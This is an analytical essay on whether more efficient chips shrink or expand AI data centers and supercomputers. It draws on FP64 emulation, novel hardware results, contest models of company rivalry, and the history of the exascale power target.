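Chip makers now give up 64-bit speed to make room for AI. Nvidia's B200 does about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the later B300 does only about 1.3 trillion, because Nvidia redesigned its matrix units for 4-bit numbers. Matsuoka gives the example of a simulation that the B300's memory could support at 4 trillion operations per second, but that the chip runs at less than half that speed. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, recovers to about 33 trillion.

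This can shift a program's limit from memory speed to arithmetic speed. Świrydowicz and colleagues project that about 50 of the 131 pieces of code they measured would reach the arithmetic limit on Nvidia's Rubin, and roughly 100 would on AMD's MI455X AI chip. They work for AMD, which gives them an interest in arguing for 64-bit hardware, but this result is worse for AMD's chip than for Nvidia's.

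Software can recover some of the lost speed. The Ozaki scheme converts each matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of shorter numbers, multiplies those on the chip's AI circuits and combines the results. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a version that did more work per watt than native 64-bit hardware.

Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese center that runs Fugaku, argues that 8-bit circuits could do most of the matrix work in science by emulating 64-bit arithmetic. In his model, emulation could reach about 135 trillion operations per second on the B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin, though Nvidia quotes about 200 trillion for Rubin. But three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations use, would take five to seven times as long as memory speed alone would require, and some sparse calculations would still run faster on the remaining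 64-bit circuits.

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested the method only on matrix multiplication. It was usually accurate, but errors grew when the numbers within a matrix differed enormously in size. On AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200, it beat native arithmetic only for matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns. For the largest matrices, it needed up to three times as much memory.

Emulation could therefore give laboratories some of AI's efficiency gains, but probably not most of them. Matsuoka's case for using emulation in memory-limited programs relies on a model and on software that keeps intermediate results on the chip. The measurements so far cover the kind of calculation where emulation works best.

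AMD plans a separate chip for science, the MI430X, which it expects to release in 2027. It projects that the chip will have 8.7 times Rubin's native 64-bit speed. Discovery and Alice Recoque, a planned European machine, will use it. If laboratories and AI companies increasingly buy different chips, a breakthrough for one group may never appear in the other's machines. The TOP500 could then show little change while AI hardware improves rapidly.

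### Three candidates for new hardware

Analog in-memory chips, photonic processors and neuromorphic chips could all save large amounts of energy. They do different calculations, and most published results cover a single chip or a small test.

An analog in-memory chip does arithmetic where it stores the weights. Each memory cell holds a weight as a conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents on a shared wire add up, so a grid of cells can multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the weights.

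*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory for deep neural network inference* (Le Gallo et al., 2023) reports that an IBM chip of this kind achieved a measured peak of 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Nvidia's H100, at its rated speed and power, does about 2.8 trillion. But the IBM chip holds only 4.2 million weights, so a model with 70 billion would need almost 17,000 chips. The measurement doesn't include the power needed to connect that many.

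Analog hardware can also solve equations fairly precisely. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo et al., 2025) describes a method that combines a rough analog solution with repeated corrections, much as HPL-MxP does. The researchers reached 24-bit precision and projected a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over digital processors. Their experiment used 16-by-16 matrices, while LineShine's Linpack run had 37.6 million unknowns. They used the method to separate signals in wireless networks, which is a more realistic early use than climate simulation.

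A photonic processor does its multiplications with light. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes one from Lightmatter that ran standard image and language models almost as accurately as electronic chips. It uses a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale. Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion operations per second from about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. The H100, a GPU from 2022, is rated at 1.4 trillion per watt at 16 bits, so the photonic processor was less efficient. It shows that photonic hardware can run real models, but not yet that it saves electricity. Photonic hardware is best suited to large matrix multiplications, so AI is a more likely use than most simulations.

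Neuromorphic chips consist of many small units that send signals only when there is something to pass on. Intel's Loihi 2 stores the strength of each connection in at most 8 bits. Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2 in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. In preliminary results, it used half as much energy as comparable models on a small GPU and produced text up to three times as fast. The model's unusual design avoids ordinary matrix multiplication, so the saving doesn't come from the chip alone.

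Loihi 2 may also suit some scientific work. In *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware*, Theilman and Aimone (2025) used it to solve the sparse equations that engineers use for heat, stress and similar problems. Solving these equations resembles the work in HPCG, on which ordinary chips perform poorly. Theilman and Aimone found that their method scaled well across the chip's cores, but their problems were far smaller than those run on leadership machines.

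| Hardware | Precision | What researchers tested | More likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory, IBM | 8-bit inputs and outputs | one chip, small image models | running AI models |
| Analog equation solver | 24-bit fixed point | 16-by-16 matrices | signal processing |
| Photonic, Lightmatter | shared-scale 16-bit | one processor, complete AI models | running AI models |
| Neuromorphic, Intel | up to 8-bit connections | a small language model, sparse equations | small AI models, some simulations |

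None of these experiments measured a data center. A full system also needs chips for the operations the new device can't do, as well as the other equipment that already uses about half of a data center's power.

### Have AI chips improved faster?

If new hardware favors AI, the energy efficiency of AI clusters should have improved faster than that of supercomputers, but the published figures are nearly the same. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 a year in the leading AI clusters, and Pilz and colleagues calculated a factor of 1.31 for the most efficient TOP500 systems. They based that calculation on figures from Benhari and colleagues, who reported 4.5 gigaflops per watt in 2013 and 65 in 2023.

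These rates measure different things, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. The AI rate uses theoretical 16-bit speed and the whole site's peak power, while the TOP500 rate uses 64-bit speed on the Linpack benchmark and the power the computer drew. The TOP500 rate also tracks the most efficient systems, which are often small, rather than the fastest, and starts six years earlier.

The AI rate also leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic because it always uses 16-bit speed. During those years some developers moved part of their training from 16 to 8 bits, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. If this change doubled the work done per watt over the six years, the yearly gain would be 1.5 times instead of 1.34.

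More recent figures diverge much further. In June 2026, the most efficient TOP500 system achieved 73.3 gigaflops per watt, only 13 percent more than the 2023 figure, or about 4 percent a year. Cozma (2026) notes in *TOP500 at ISC'26* that, for the first time, the ten most efficient systems were the same as on the previous list. By contrast, Epoch AI's figures for the largest AI sites imply that efficiency has risen about 40 percent a year since mid-2024.

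Supercomputers may catch up somewhat when machines with AMD's new scientific chip arrive, since efficiency records tend to jump with each generation. But the similar rates up to 2023 are weak evidence that future hardware will help AI and scientific computing equally.

### How much of each machine is in use?

A machine can be busy all day and still do only a small part of the arithmetic it's capable of. "Utilization" can mean the share of hours the machine is in use or the share of its possible arithmetic that it does, and neither measure gives its average power draw.

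Laboratories and AI companies both keep their machines busy for most of the available hours. INCITE's awards on Frontier, which make up at most 60 percent of the machine's time, imply that at least 62 million node-hours are planned for all users in 2026. That is 71 percent of what Frontier could deliver if every node ran all year, though actual use could be higher or lower than planned.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its largest model spent more than 90 percent of a 54-day period in productive training, despite 466 interruptions. Demand from users varies more. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek served users with an average of 227 servers over one day, 82 percent of the peak of 278. At night it moved some servers to research and training, so they didn't necessarily stand idle.

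Arithmetic utilization differs much more. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent of its chips' theoretical 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's servers processed about 434 billion tokens that day, excluding those for which they reused stored results. At roughly 74 billion operations per token, that is about 21 percent of the chips' 16-bit speed, or 10 percent of their 8-bit speed. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

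Scientific programs can score far lower. LineShine reached 80 percent of its theoretical speed on Linpack but less than 1 percent on HPCG. A simulation of a whole human brain, one of its largest applications, ran at 24.4 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, according to Dongarra. That is about 1 percent of those nodes' theoretical 64-bit speed. A brain simulation consists largely of moving signals between cells, so a low percentage doesn't mean the machine was badly used.

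Power follows neither measure closely, because a chip waiting for data still draws electricity. During Linpack, El Capitan drew 82 percent of the 36 megawatts that Dongarra lists for it, compared with the 71 percent average that Epoch AI assumes for AI equipment. El Capitan's average over a year is probably below 82 percent, since Linpack is unusually demanding.

Low arithmetic utilization limits the benefit of faster chips. If DeepSeek's servers had ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory and networks, they wouldn't serve ten times as many users. But low utilization also leaves AI companies room to expand through better software. A company that raised its utilization from 20 to 40 percent could do twice the work on the same chips, and its power draw would probably rise by much less than half.

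### One machine and many sites

The government record tracks the largest single machine. Linpack requires a machine's processors to exchange data constantly, so they have to sit close together. AI companies can spread much of their work over many sites, so the largest site may be a poor guide to a company's total computing power.

Serving users is the easiest work to spread across sites. Each request needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, so a company can put copies wherever it has space and power. Training is harder to divide because every part of the system has to work on the same model. One method gives each site a full copy of the model and different training data. The sites calculate changes to the weights separately, then exchange and average those changes.

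Sites would normally have to exchange updates after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which cut communication 500-fold without making the model worse. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, according to its *Gemini* report (2023).

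Pilz and colleagues count chips as one AI supercomputer only if they are on the same continuous campus. The largest, Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, while the American systems in their dataset together had the computing capacity of 850,000 H100 chips. The dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of all capacity, so Colossus probably made up 2 to 5 percent of the American total.

The largest training runs don't determine the size of the largest sites either. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Companies also lengthened those runs by a factor of 1.4 each year, so they could train larger models without expanding their sites as fast.

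If a company with a one-gigawatt site builds four more sites of half a gigawatt each, its total power capacity triples but its largest site doesn't grow. Someone who tracked only the largest site might conclude that better chips had stopped the growth of AI's footprint. So far, the largest site has kept pace with the total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site and of the whole world have both recently doubled about every seven months.

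The TOP500 can't supply the missing evidence because, as Cozma points out, it omits giant AI systems such as Colossus 2, which has more than 550,000 Nvidia GPUs. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centers taking up new hardware.

A fairer comparison would be between all of a government's machines and all of a company's sites. The three American exascale machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, together draw 93 megawatts on Linpack. Colossus 2, only one of xAI's sites, had about ten times that much power capacity by June 2026.

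## Does rivalry among AI companies change the response?

xAI built Colossus 2 to compete with other companies, whereas a weapons laboratory loses no customers when another laboratory buys a faster machine. Suppose a new chip lets every AI company train its current model at a tenth of the cost. A company could keep the saving, but its rivals could use the same chip to train a much better model and take its customers. So a company that is judged against its rivals will probably spend the saving on a better model rather than enjoy a smaller bill. If so, rivalry should make AI companies even less likely than laboratories to shrink their sites when hardware improves.

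### Leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they tend to stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, even as smaller developers reach the level the leaders had reached a few years earlier.

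The performance effect depends on developers continuing to spend as much as before. The basic model assumes that they do, so it can't show how spending responds to a better chip. Pilz, Heim and Brown later drop this assumption and note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, but they treat that rise as a separate trend rather than a result of efficiency.

Later data fit both effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computing that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. At the frontier, however, greater training computing explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance.

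The computing used for the top-scoring models grew roughly 5,000-fold, though that figure depends heavily on the choice of early model as the starting point. Cheaper chips can explain very little of this growth. At the rate for leading clusters, the hardware cost of a given computing speed only halved over the period. Most of the growth came from using far more hardware, or using it for longer, so the leading developers clearly didn't settle for their old performance and keep the savings. The study can't show whether they would have spent less if chips hadn't improved.

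### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists often model rivalry of this kind as a contest in which each firm's share of a prize equals its share of everyone's effort. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, give the standard version. Applied to AI, effort is computing, x, each unit of which costs c, and the prize V is what customers will pay for AI in total:

profit of firm i = V × (xᵢ ÷ total computing of all firms) − c × xᵢ

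A firm adds computing until one more dollar of it brings in just one more dollar of revenue. If n firms are equal, each buys V(n − 1) ÷ (n²c) units. Multiplying by the unit cost c gives what each firm spends:

spending per firm = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

When four firms compete for a prize of $400 billion, each spends $75 billion, takes in $100 billion and keeps $25 billion. If one of them spent only $50 billion while the others stayed at $75 billion, its next $1 billion of spending would bring in about $1.19 billion, so it would gain by spending more.

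More rivals means more spending. Two firms would spend $200 billion between them, four spend $300 billion, and ten would spend $360 billion. (A firm with no rivals would spend almost nothing, which is an artifact of the model, since a real monopolist still has to build something that people want to buy.)

The unit cost c doesn't appear in the spending formula. If a new chip makes computing ten times cheaper for everyone, each firm buys ten times as much and still spends $75 billion. Rivalry raises spending, but an efficiency gain that all firms share doesn't raise it further.

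A laboratory with a fixed budget responds in the same way, so its power draw again depends on the type of chip. If the new chip saves only electricity, power draw falls sharply even when the laboratory has rivals.

The model does support the first half of the argument, that no firm can afford to keep the saving. The table shows what happens to one of the four firms, A, after computing becomes ten times cheaper. In the last row, A chooses the level of spending that earns it the most.

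| | A's spending | A's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four spend as much as before | $75 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Only A keeps its old amount of computing | $7.5 billion | $5 billion | $54 billion |
| All four keep their old amount | $7.5 billion | $92.5 billion | $92.5 billion |
| Only A's rivals keep their old amount | $72 billion | $233 billion | $24 billion |

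The firms would all be much richer if none of them expanded, but each can do better by expanding while the others hold back.

### When the contest isn't so even

A new chip may reach one company before the others. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own hardware, and that their internal teams probably pay less for it and get it early. Solving the four-firm contest with unequal costs gives these results:

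| Cost of computing for the firm with the new chip | Its spending | Each rival's spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its rivals' | $75 billion | $75 billion | $300 billion |
| Half | $98 billion | $49 billion | $245 billion |
| A tenth | $35 billion | $12 billion | $72 billion |

A moderate advantage makes the leader spend more, but its rivals together cut back by more than the leader adds. With a very large advantage, even the leader spends less, because its rivals have nearly given up and it can stay ahead without spending much. If hardware cost per watt stays the same, power draw falls in proportion to total spending. So a breakthrough that one company kept to itself could reduce the industry's power draw, which is the opposite of what the racing argument predicts.

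A company that gets the chip last may drop out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that in a three-player contest, a player stays out if its cost, relative to the value it puts on winning, exceeds the sum of the other two players' relative costs. By the same reasoning, if one of four otherwise equal firms is left with old chips, it drops out once the new chip cuts its rivals' costs by more than a third. The remaining three would then spend $89 billion each, or $267 billion in total.

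A shared gain raises spending only if the prize grows. If much cheaper computing makes AI useful enough to raise the prize from $400 billion to $600 billion, each of the four firms spends $112.5 billion instead of $75 billion. The racing argument therefore depends on the claim that demand will expand, because rivalry leads firms to build larger data centers when the market grows but doesn't itself make the market grow.

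Extra computing may also win customers less easily than the model assumes. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) considers contests with diminishing returns, in which a firm's share depends on its computing raised to the power 1/γ, and shows that n firms together spend (1/γ) × (n − 1)/n of the prize. At γ = 2, a firm with four times a rival's computing wins only twice the rival's share, and the four firms spend $150 billion in total, half as much as before. An efficiency gain shared by all four still cancels out, leaving total spending unchanged.

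How quickly returns diminish in AI is disputed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a scaling law in which doubling the computing removes only about 10 percent of a model's avoidable prediction error. They compare a leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer who always spends $1,000, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Under their assumptions, the leader's advantage peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, because both models approach the same limit. Their data on real models are mixed. The gap to the best has narrowed quickly among models that cost about the same to run, but it looks constant or even growing among models of a similar size.

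A year later, an overlapping group showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the result depends on how one measures performance. They proved that the gap always vanishes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but can last forever on a measure without one, such as the length of task an agent can complete. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours will eventually see little difference between the leader's model and a cheap one, while an engineer who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the best model.

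Companies should therefore have less reason to outspend each other on uses that a cheap model already handles well. The argument is weaker for work whose value comes from beating an opponent. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the examples of trading and litigation, where whoever has a slightly better model could take most of the gains.

### Did governments race?

Government supercomputer programs also faced rivals, at least twice. In 2002, for example, the Earth Simulator, built by NEC for the Japanese government, became the world's fastest computer at 35.86 teraflops (trillion FLOP/s). Some American vendors dismissed it as old technology or a publicity stunt, and an IBM vice president told MIT Technology Review that IBM could build something just as fast if someone gave it $400 million for a single computer.

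Washington took it more seriously. In May 2002, advisers to the DOE Office of Science (2002) called for "a major new initiative" to regain leadership, noting that earlier plans had assumed very tight budgets. That November, CBS News reported that the Energy Department had announced a $290 million contract with IBM for two machines, ASCI Purple and Blue Gene/L. The House Science Committee (2003) held a hearing on whether the country was losing ground. The department also asked for a study of American supercomputing, according to the National Academies, and the president's 2004 budget request set up a task force, according to Washington Technology's *Return of the supercomputers* (2004). In November 2004, Blue Gene/L regained first place for the United States at 70.72 teraflops, about twice the Earth Simulator's speed. Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars* (2004) called it a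 win.

Purchases seem to have changed less than the politics did. The IBM contract comes to about $520 million in 2025 dollars, or $260 million per machine. Trinity cost $237 million twelve years later and Summit about $200 million, so there was no lasting jump in what the government paid for a leading computer. The department might well have bought ASCI Purple anyway, because it continued a series of weapons machines that began before the Earth Simulator. Not everyone at the department was trying to win. Dona Crawford, a senior official at Lawrence Livermore, called first place on the TOP500 "a silly way to measure leadership" in Route Fifty's *Feds look at the big computer picture* (2003).

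Prices rose much more during the contest with China over exascale machines. Frontier and El Capitan each cost three to four times as much as Summit. *A New Frontier* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, presents supercomputing as a field where nations compete for industrial and military strength. But the prices can't show how much of the increase was due to China, since the laboratories also wanted exascale simulations for their own work and a machine that fast would have been expensive anyway.

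Even if rivalry with China explains the whole American response, that response was slow. The United States signed the Frontier and El Capitan contracts in 2019, six years after Tianhe-2 took first place. In the six years after 2019, hardware budgets for the leading AI clusters grew 1.9 times a year, or about 47-fold in total. When LineShine took the lead in June 2026, the next big American machine was already on order and two years away. Governments race as AI companies do, but in occasional steps, and in both cases they were reacting to a rival's machine, not to a better chip.

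### Do AI companies match each other's spending?

Executives talk as if falling behind is the greater danger. In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Even after Alphabet's shares fell that month, Subhani (2026) judged in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* that the big technology companies were unlikely to give up. The results from Mertens and colleagues suggest why, since developers without enough computing tend to fall behind at the frontier.

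Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the opposite risk. He said in February 2026 that if a company buys computing for tenfold yearly growth and gets only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). That risk is a reason not to match a richer rival's spending dollar for dollar. Even so, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown enormously.

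The four biggest spenders have fairly similar plans for 2026, between $145 billion and $220 billion each, and those plans have risen together. The companies seem to be matching each other, which the contest model doesn't predict. Suppose three of the four firms raise their combined spending from $225 billion to $300 billion and the prize stays at $400 billion. The fourth firm's best reply is to cut its own spending from $75 billion to $46 billion, because each dollar now wins a smaller share. A company that matches its rivals' increases must think the prize has grown or that extra computing matters more than before. It may infer this from its rivals' spending, or all the companies may be responding to demand from the same customers.

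Similar budgets are therefore better evidence of companies expecting a larger market than of companies copying each other. A clearer test would be how rivals respond when a company changes its spending for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in autumn 2026, which it blamed on late suppliers, is close to such a case. Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027, but one small cut is weak evidence, and Alphabet had many reasons of its own to increase spending.

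### Competing on price

Rivalry can also push companies to offer the same performance for less. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5, and that both companies said they were passing efficiency savings on to customers.

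Competition from Chinese companies was part of the reason OpenAI cut its prices in July. Moonshot and DeepSeek have won customers from Silicon Valley to Europe, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model over the summer, Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Chinese companies are also undercutting each other. Analysts quoted by Jiang (2026) in *AI for less* expect the price cuts to continue because the models are becoming more alike and cheaper to serve.

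That fits the idea that a lead is worth less once cheap models are good enough. It also weakens the racing argument, because a company that passes a saving on to customers isn't spending it on a larger model. Whether its sites grow then depends on how many more tokens customers buy at the lower price, and the short-run evidence doesn't suggest they buy enough to cause backfire.

Price wars can also reduce the prize. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war is making it harder for the two companies to profit from AI. If the price war cut the prize in the four-firm contest from $400 billion to $300 billion, each firm would spend $56 billion on computing instead of $75 billion. But low prices may attract enough new customers to make up for this, and serving them takes chips.

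Both kinds of rivalry are happening at once, probably in different parts of the market. The September releases were aimed at everyday business use, not at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that scale dominates at the frontier, while efficiency matters most below it. The same companies could therefore use a better chip both to lower the cost of routine AI work and to do bigger training runs.

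### Agreements to slow down

The firms in the contest would each make $92.5 billion instead of $25 billion if they could all agree not to expand. AI executives have proposed something similar for safety reasons. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

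*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks. In its model, two firms keep advancing a technology, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though never earlier than a monopolist would. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster, and they always do if they trust each other too little. The firms choose when to stop, not how much to spend, so the model is more useful for judging whether a slowdown could hold than for predicting the size of data centers.

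In mid-September Amodei published a plan to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

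Even a legal agreement might do little to reduce the companies' demand for electricity. Amodei's plan covers the development of the most advanced models, so a company could follow it and still build as many data centers as it liked to serve its existing models.

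## What happens when electricity or chips, not money, set the limit?

Customers, investors and rivals can give an AI company reasons to build data centers, but it still needs enough chips to fill them and enough electricity to run them. American supercomputer planners began to worry about electricity in the late 2000s, when they started designing a machine that could reach an exaflop.

### The 20-megawatt target

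In 2008, when the fastest computer had just passed one petaflop, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored a study of how to build one a thousand times as fast by 2015. Power was the hardest problem. Peter Kogge, who led the study, recalls in OLCF's *The Road to Exascale* (2021) that the group's best forecast of power use in 2015 was more than three times its goal. OLCF is the Oak Ridge facility that now runs Frontier.

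By 2011, DARPA and the Department of Energy both aimed to run an exaflop machine on no more than 20 megawatts, according to HPCwire's *Powering Up Exascale* (2011). They were worried about the electricity bill, since a megawatt cost about $1 million a year, or 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. In *The Opportunities and Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2010), Ashby, Beckman and colleagues advised the department that an exaflop machine built with the technology of the day would cost over $2.5 billion a year to power. At the same price per megawatt, it would draw over 2,500 megawatts.

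To reach an exaflop on 20 megawatts, a machine has to do 50 gigaflops per watt. The Register reported in 2012 that the most efficient supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/Q, reached a little more than 2. At that efficiency, an exaflop would take almost 500 megawatts.

Other early power forecasts were also high: *Slimming down supercomputers* (Manke, 2016) cites a 2008 prediction of 1,000 megawatts, and ITPro Today's *Exascale Computing = GigaWatts of Power* (2010) reported one of up to 7,000. The table compares these forecasts with later machines. Summit's figure comes from slides by Geist, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer for supercomputing. The last two rows divide power by Linpack speed, using the entries in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026).

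| Forecast or machine | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|
| Forecast from 2008 | 1,000 |
| Forecasts from 2010 | 2,500 to 7,000 |
| Blue Gene/Q, 2012 | almost 500 |
| Summit, 2018 | 65 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 18.2 |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 16.4 |

Frontier and El Capitan both met the target per exaflop, but they draw about 25 and 30 megawatts in total because each is faster than one exaflop. Germany's JUPITER is the only exascale machine on the list that draws less than 20 megawatts in total. An Oak Ridge manager told Grush (*Not Lonely at the Top*, 2022) that Frontier needed only about 15 megawatts per exaflop, a figure presumably based on its theoretical speed rather than its Linpack score.

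The forecasts were so high because they assumed hardware wouldn't change much. Planners expected to need exotic technology to do better, but Geist told OLCF that exascale came through "very incremental steps". Much of the improvement came from GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. From 2012 to 2020, the department also paid chip and computer makers to improve efficiency.

In the exascale program, the buyers first chose a speed and a power ceiling, then paid manufacturers to develop hardware that would fit both. This partly reverses the order in the argument from supercomputers to AI, where better hardware comes first.

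### A physical limit or a choice?

Oak Ridge could have powered a much larger machine. The Next Platform reports that its computing facility has a supply of over 100 megawatts, about four times what Frontier draws. The department later loosened its target to 20 to 30 megawatts in a briefing for vendors, according to CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems*, and El Capitan came in just under 30. So the ceiling was mostly a choice, though there were practical reasons for it, such as The Register's point that nobody was going to build a power station for one computer.

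Some people thought it was the wrong choice. Andrew Jones of the Numerical Algorithms Group, a software company, argued in 2011 that if supercomputing was as valuable as its supporters claimed, it was worth the cost of the electricity.

At $1 million per megawatt per year, Frontier's electricity costs about $25 million a year, or $123 million over five years, a fifth of its $600 million contract price. If Frontier drew 100 megawatts, five years of electricity would cost $500 million, nearly as much as the machine. The money would also have to come from the department's yearly operating funds. Barbara Helland, a manager at the department, told Manke that "as someone who has to pay the power bill" she wanted to be able to afford to run the machines.

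R&D World went further and estimated that powering a computer over its lifetime costs nearly as much as buying it. That looks too high for the leading machines. Five years of electricity costs about $5 per watt at the department's price, while Frontier cost about $24 per watt.

The 20-megawatt target was therefore largely a limit on spending, expressed in megawatts. It helps explain why government machines have stayed in the tens of megawatts, but it may not have changed their size much. HPCwire extrapolated the power draw of the top five machines to an average of 28 megawatts in 2019. Frontier and El Capitan drew close to that a few years later.

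An AI company has much less reason to adopt such a ceiling. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so the company has to earn at least $8.5 million a year from each megawatt to break even. A company that can earn that much will be willing to spend $1 million on the electricity.

### Why AI sites run short of power

AI companies can afford electricity, but they can't always get it when they want it. A large site usually needs a new grid connection. The utility has to check whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and it may have to build a substation with large transformers, which lower the voltage. A company that doesn't want to wait can install its own gas turbines, but it needs air pollution permits and a manufacturer that can deliver the turbines soon. Neighbors may oppose the permits.

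The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported that month in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory to slow growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers won't build all of them.

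Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, ran into most of these problems. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved 150 megawatts for it. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the site required about twice that in March 2025. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them that spring and objected that xAI was running them without air permits. In July, the county health department issued a permit for 15.

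xAI got Colossus past 150 megawatts despite the slow grid connection by finding a more contentious source of power. In the exascale program, by contrast, Oak Ridge had spare power that the planners chose not to use. An electricity shortage often limits how fast an AI company can expand a site, and the company has good reason to look for a way around it.

### What a better chip does at a full site

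If a company can't get more power for a site, a more efficient chip lets it sell more computing from the same megawatts. Suppose a one-gigawatt site sells $10 billion of computing a year. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, with about $2.1 billion going to electricity and the building and the other $6.4 billion mostly to chips and other computing equipment. The table shows what happens if the owner refills the site with equipment that does twice as much computing per watt, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

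| Billions of dollars a year | Old equipment | New equipment, same price per unit of speed | New equipment, price 28 percent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Computing equipment | 6.4 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| Electricity and building | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Profit | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The site draws one gigawatt in every column, so the new equipment saves the owner nothing on electricity. But revenue per megawatt doubles, and profit more than triples unless the supplier charges more for the equipment.

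This works for one site, but if every company did the same, the extra computing could push prices down. If the price of computing fell by a quarter, the site in the middle column would take in $15 billion, and its profit would almost disappear. The owner would probably keep the site full, since it is already built, but would have little reason to build another.

Better chips can also delay the next site when prices hold up. If a company refits its existing sites with chips that are k times as efficient, and its need for computing grows by a factor of g each year, then:

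delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The same improvement in chip efficiency could delay construction much longer during a slowdown than during a boom. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. For a company growing at that rate, a chip that is twice as efficient delays the next site by seven months, and one that is ten times as efficient delays it by almost two years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the delays would be about 20 months and almost six years.

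The company's delay might not be visible, though. If it gave up an approved grid connection, it could wait years for another, so it might build the site early and install the hardware later.

### When chips are scarce

A shortage of chips leads to a different result, because:

power = number of chips × power per chip

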